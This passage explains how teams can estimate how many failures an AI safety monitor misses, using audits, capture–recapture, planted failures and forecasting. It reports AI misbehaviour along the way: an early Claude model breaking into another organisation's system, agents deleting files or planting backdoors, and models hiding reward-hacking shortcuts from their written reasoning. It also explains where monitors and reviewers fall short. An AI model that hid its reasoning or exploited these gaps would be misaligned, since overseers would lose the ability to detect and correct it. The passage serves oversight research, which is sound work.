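Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose screening test was positive, so a study of confirmed diagnoses overstates the share of cases the screening test finds. In monitoring, the bias can make a harmful change look like an improvement. In the earlier example of four thresholds for one monitor, going from the most sensitive threshold to the strictest raised precision from 1.8% to 36%, but it also raised misses from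 5 a day to 44. Reviewers who saw only the flags would have noticed the better precision but not the additional misses.

### The cost of a random audit

The direct way to count missed failures is to read a random sample of the outputs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 80 of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 98,900 sessions go unflagged, and 20 of them are bad, or about one in 5,000. To find ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged sessions, which would cost $250,000 at $5 a review.

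The audit gives the catch rate through this formula:

catch rate = catches / (catches + bad share of the audited sessions × number of unflagged sessions)

Ten misses are still too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. A count of ten is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, so the team's estimate of 80% would have a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 89%.

Smaller audits usually find no misses. A sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions would contain none two times in three. From such a result, a team can infer only an upper limit on the miss rate, which the rule of three gives. If an event's true rate is r, the chance that it never occurs in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After zero events in n cases, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

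If an audit of 3,000 unflagged sessions finds no bad ones, fewer than about one unflagged session in 1,000 is bad. That could still mean 99 misses a day, so if the monitor catches 80 a day, its catch rate could be as low as 45%. The same calculation is far more informative on known failures. A monitor that misses none of 300 known failures has a miss rate below about 1%, provided those failures resemble the ones it encounters in use.

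By the same rule, a small test can establish little. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did very well on the 21 real transcripts of severe misbehaviour mentioned earlier, but even a perfect score on that many failures would leave a miss rate of up to about 14% possible. Repeated attempts on the same transcripts don't count as additional failures.

### Sampling by suspicion score

Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and many missed failures probably score just below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the team therefore divides the unflagged outputs into bands by score, audits a different share of each band, and scales up the number of failures found in each to estimate the band's total.

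Suppose 16 of the 20 daily misses are among the 2,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores, and the other 4 are among the remaining 96,900. With reviews divided optimally between the two groups, about 16,000 reviews spread over several days would be as precise as 50,000 random ones.

Nearly four-fifths of those reviews should go to the low-suspicion band, because each miss found there represents many more that nobody read. Reviewers would find about 29 misses in the high-suspicion band and, on average, half a miss in the low-suspicion band. Even if they found none in the low-suspicion band, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 23 misses a day there. Suspicion scores therefore help little in counting failures that the monitor scores as completely unsuspicious.

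Importance sampling gives each output a chance of selection that rises with its score. The team then counts each failure it finds as one divided by that chance, as Ameur and colleagues do to estimate overall failure rates. The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of selection. But if the chance falls too steeply as scores drop, a single low-scoring failure can count as thousands and make the estimate very unstable.

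*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested both designs and a combination that applies importance sampling within each band. The tests estimated the error rates of ordinary classifiers, not of monitors for AI systems. The table shows how many times smaller each method's mean squared error was than that of random sampling with the same number of labels.

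| Data | Errors | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

In the first row, 500 random labels would include only about two errors. The combined design made 500 labels about as useful as 3,200 random ones. The gains were much smaller where errors were common. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly.

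The combination is not always the best of the three, as the second row shows. The table gives representative results from a larger set of trials, which varied the bands and how steeply the chance of selection rose with the score. A team normally has to choose both settings before it has any labels, so its gains may be smaller. For the handwritten digits, the chance was deliberately made to rise slowly, so an image with a ten-thousandth of another's score still had a tenth of its chance of selection.

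### Reports and other detectors

A second way of finding failures can reveal what the monitor missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many animals in a new catch already have marks. For failures, the formula is:

total failures ≈ (found by the monitor × found by the other source) / found by both

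Suppose the monitor finds 80 bad sessions and users report 10, of which the monitor had flagged 8. The estimated total is 80 × 10 / 8, or 100, so the monitor missed about 20. The estimate uses the monitor's catch rate on the failures that users reported. With only ten reports, though, 8 out of 10 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The method assumes that the two sources find failures independently, which is often false because both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose half of the 100 failures are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, while users report 18% of the obvious ones and 2% of the subtle ones. The monitor still catches 80 and users still report 10, but on average the monitor also catches 9.6 of those 10. The formula then gives a total of 83 failures and a miss rate of 4%, when the true miss rate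 is 20%. Using another AI monitor as the second source carries the same risk, since AI graders tend to make the same mistakes.

Public reports are probably skewed toward visible failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 15 as hidden backdoors. Backdoors may be rarer, but users are also much more likely to notice deleted files than a hidden backdoor. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. They are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a monitor's designers had not considered than for calculating the monitor's miss rate.

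#### Failures that no monitor read

A monitor can also miss a failure because it was never in the set the monitor searched. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system.

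The fourth incident was not among the original 141,000 transcripts, so an audit of the unflagged ones could not have found it, however large the sample. It was found because somebody assembled the records again for a different purpose. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to SecurityWeek, found no more cases of comparable or greater severity. The way the fourth incident was found suggests that a team should audit its list of what it monitors as well as the monitor's verdicts.

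### Planting known failures

A team can also add known failures to the stream and count how many the monitor flags. This takes much less work than searching for natural misses, because nobody has to read the unflagged traffic. With about 250 planted failures, a team could estimate a miss rate of 20% to within about 5 percentage points. The planted failures must differ from one another, because 250 versions of one failure mostly test whether the monitor recognises that failure.

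Some AI companies use planted failures to test how they monitor their internal agents. This monitoring is mostly "offline", meaning that a monitor reads the record of a run after the run has finished. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitor, which analyses an agent's reasoning and tool use and sends suspicious cases to people.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* assesses what outsiders can learn from the companies' published tests. The research organisation knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test their monitors on synthetic transcripts containing the kind of harmful action that a misaligned model might take. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how effective either company's monitoring is overall.

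Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach a person, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious cases, this is weak evidence that the monitor misses few failures, as in the capture–recapture example.

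The missing figures matter because losses multiply along the way:

overall catch rate = share of bad runs monitored × share of those flagged × share of flags that reach a reviewer × share that the reviewer escalates

If the four shares were 95%, 90%, 80% and 75%, the system would catch 51% of bad runs, but a company that published only the second share could truthfully report 90%.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends publishing the delay between an attack and its detection. An offline monitor reviews actions only after they happen, so detecting an attack after a week may be much less useful than detecting it after an hour.

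#### Planted cases that are too easy

GovAI's last recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, because otherwise the other figures mean little. People can only plant failures they have thought of, and the monitor's designers have probably thought of the same ones. In the earlier test, for example, where the instructions for OpenAI's monitor did not cover the severe cases, it underrated more than half of them.

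One way to check whether planted failures are realistic is to compare their suspicion scores with those of real failures. If the planted ones score much higher, the test is too easy. The real failures should come from audits or reports, because those the monitor flagged were selected for their high scores. A team may have only a handful of such failures, so the check can expose a very unrealistic test but can't show that a test is realistic.

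### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another approach is to estimate how often the model fails, without waiting for failures in deployment. A model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if it is repeated a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set, then extrapolate to the highest probability expected in a much larger set.

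Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

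Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of worst-query risk for misuse, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole test set. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they give false reassurance.

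The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, so they do not allow for attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. They are also too rough for counting a monitor's misses. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20 when estimating the chance that at least one output in a deployment shows a given behaviour. That may be accurate enough to warn a team that a failure is coming. But if a forecast of 100 failures a day could be off by that much, subtracting the 80 that a monitor caught would not give a useful estimate of how many it missed.

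#### Making rare answers common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to measure the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling's results using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

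Testing a model once on each request can miss most of the requests it would answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

An AI grader decided which answers were harmful, and its false alarms matter a lot when harmful answers are this rare. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The real false alarm rate was probably lower, because another model, Olmo 3 7B, had a flagged answer for only 17.9% of requests in the same test. Importance sampling cannot correct the grader's errors, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers. That estimate includes false alarms and leaves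 out any harm the grader misses.

Newer methods change how the samples are drawn. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the original model rather than an altered one. As the model writes many answers, the method periodically uses signals from inside the model to shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Like importance sampling, this reduces the number of samples needed but still requires a reliable way to recognise a failure.

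### Reviewers who miss rare failures

Reviewers' mistakes can distort an audit's estimate of the catch rate. Suppose the reviewers in the random audit wrongly label one sound session in 1,000 as bad. Among 50,000 unflagged sessions, they would count about 50 sound sessions as misses along with the 10 real ones, and the estimated catch rate would fall from 80% to about 40%. A second reviewer could correct this error by checking only the 60 or so sessions labeled bad.

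Real failures that the reviewers overlook are harder to correct for, since nobody knows which sessions to check again. If reviewers recognised only 7 of the 10 misses, the team would estimate a catch rate of 85%, which is higher than the monitor's true rate.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the threshold for reporting a target, not to a reduced ability to tell targets from other objects. Rare targets therefore made people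 more lenient in the sense used for AI graders.

These figures may not carry over to reading transcripts, which is a different task from searching images. But the targets in a random audit, at one in 5,000, are much rarer than those in the experiments. In the experiment on permission requests described earlier, testers also became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many harmless ones.

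In the later visual search experiments, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again. A team could do something similar by planting known failures among the audited sessions and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. If reviewers recognise 70% of the planted failures, the team can also divide the number of natural misses the reviewers find by 0.7 to estimate the total, though planted failures may be easier to recognise.

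### Failures that become harder to see

A miss rate measured last year may be too low for this year's model, because training can make failures less visible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of the model's reward-hacking shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.

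If the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the beginning the numbers would be:

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would report a fall of about 10% even though its miss rate had more than tripled.

In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though it comes from one pair of small runs. Pressure aimed at shortcuts may not be the only cause. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar result from a common training penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. In those experiments,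 the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

Planted failures can hide this kind of change. If a team wrote its test cases when models usually mentioned their shortcuts, the monitor will keep catching those cases, and the measured miss rate will stay near 11% while the real one rises to 36%. The team needs evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning to notice the difference. Google had such evidence because it also examined the solutions.
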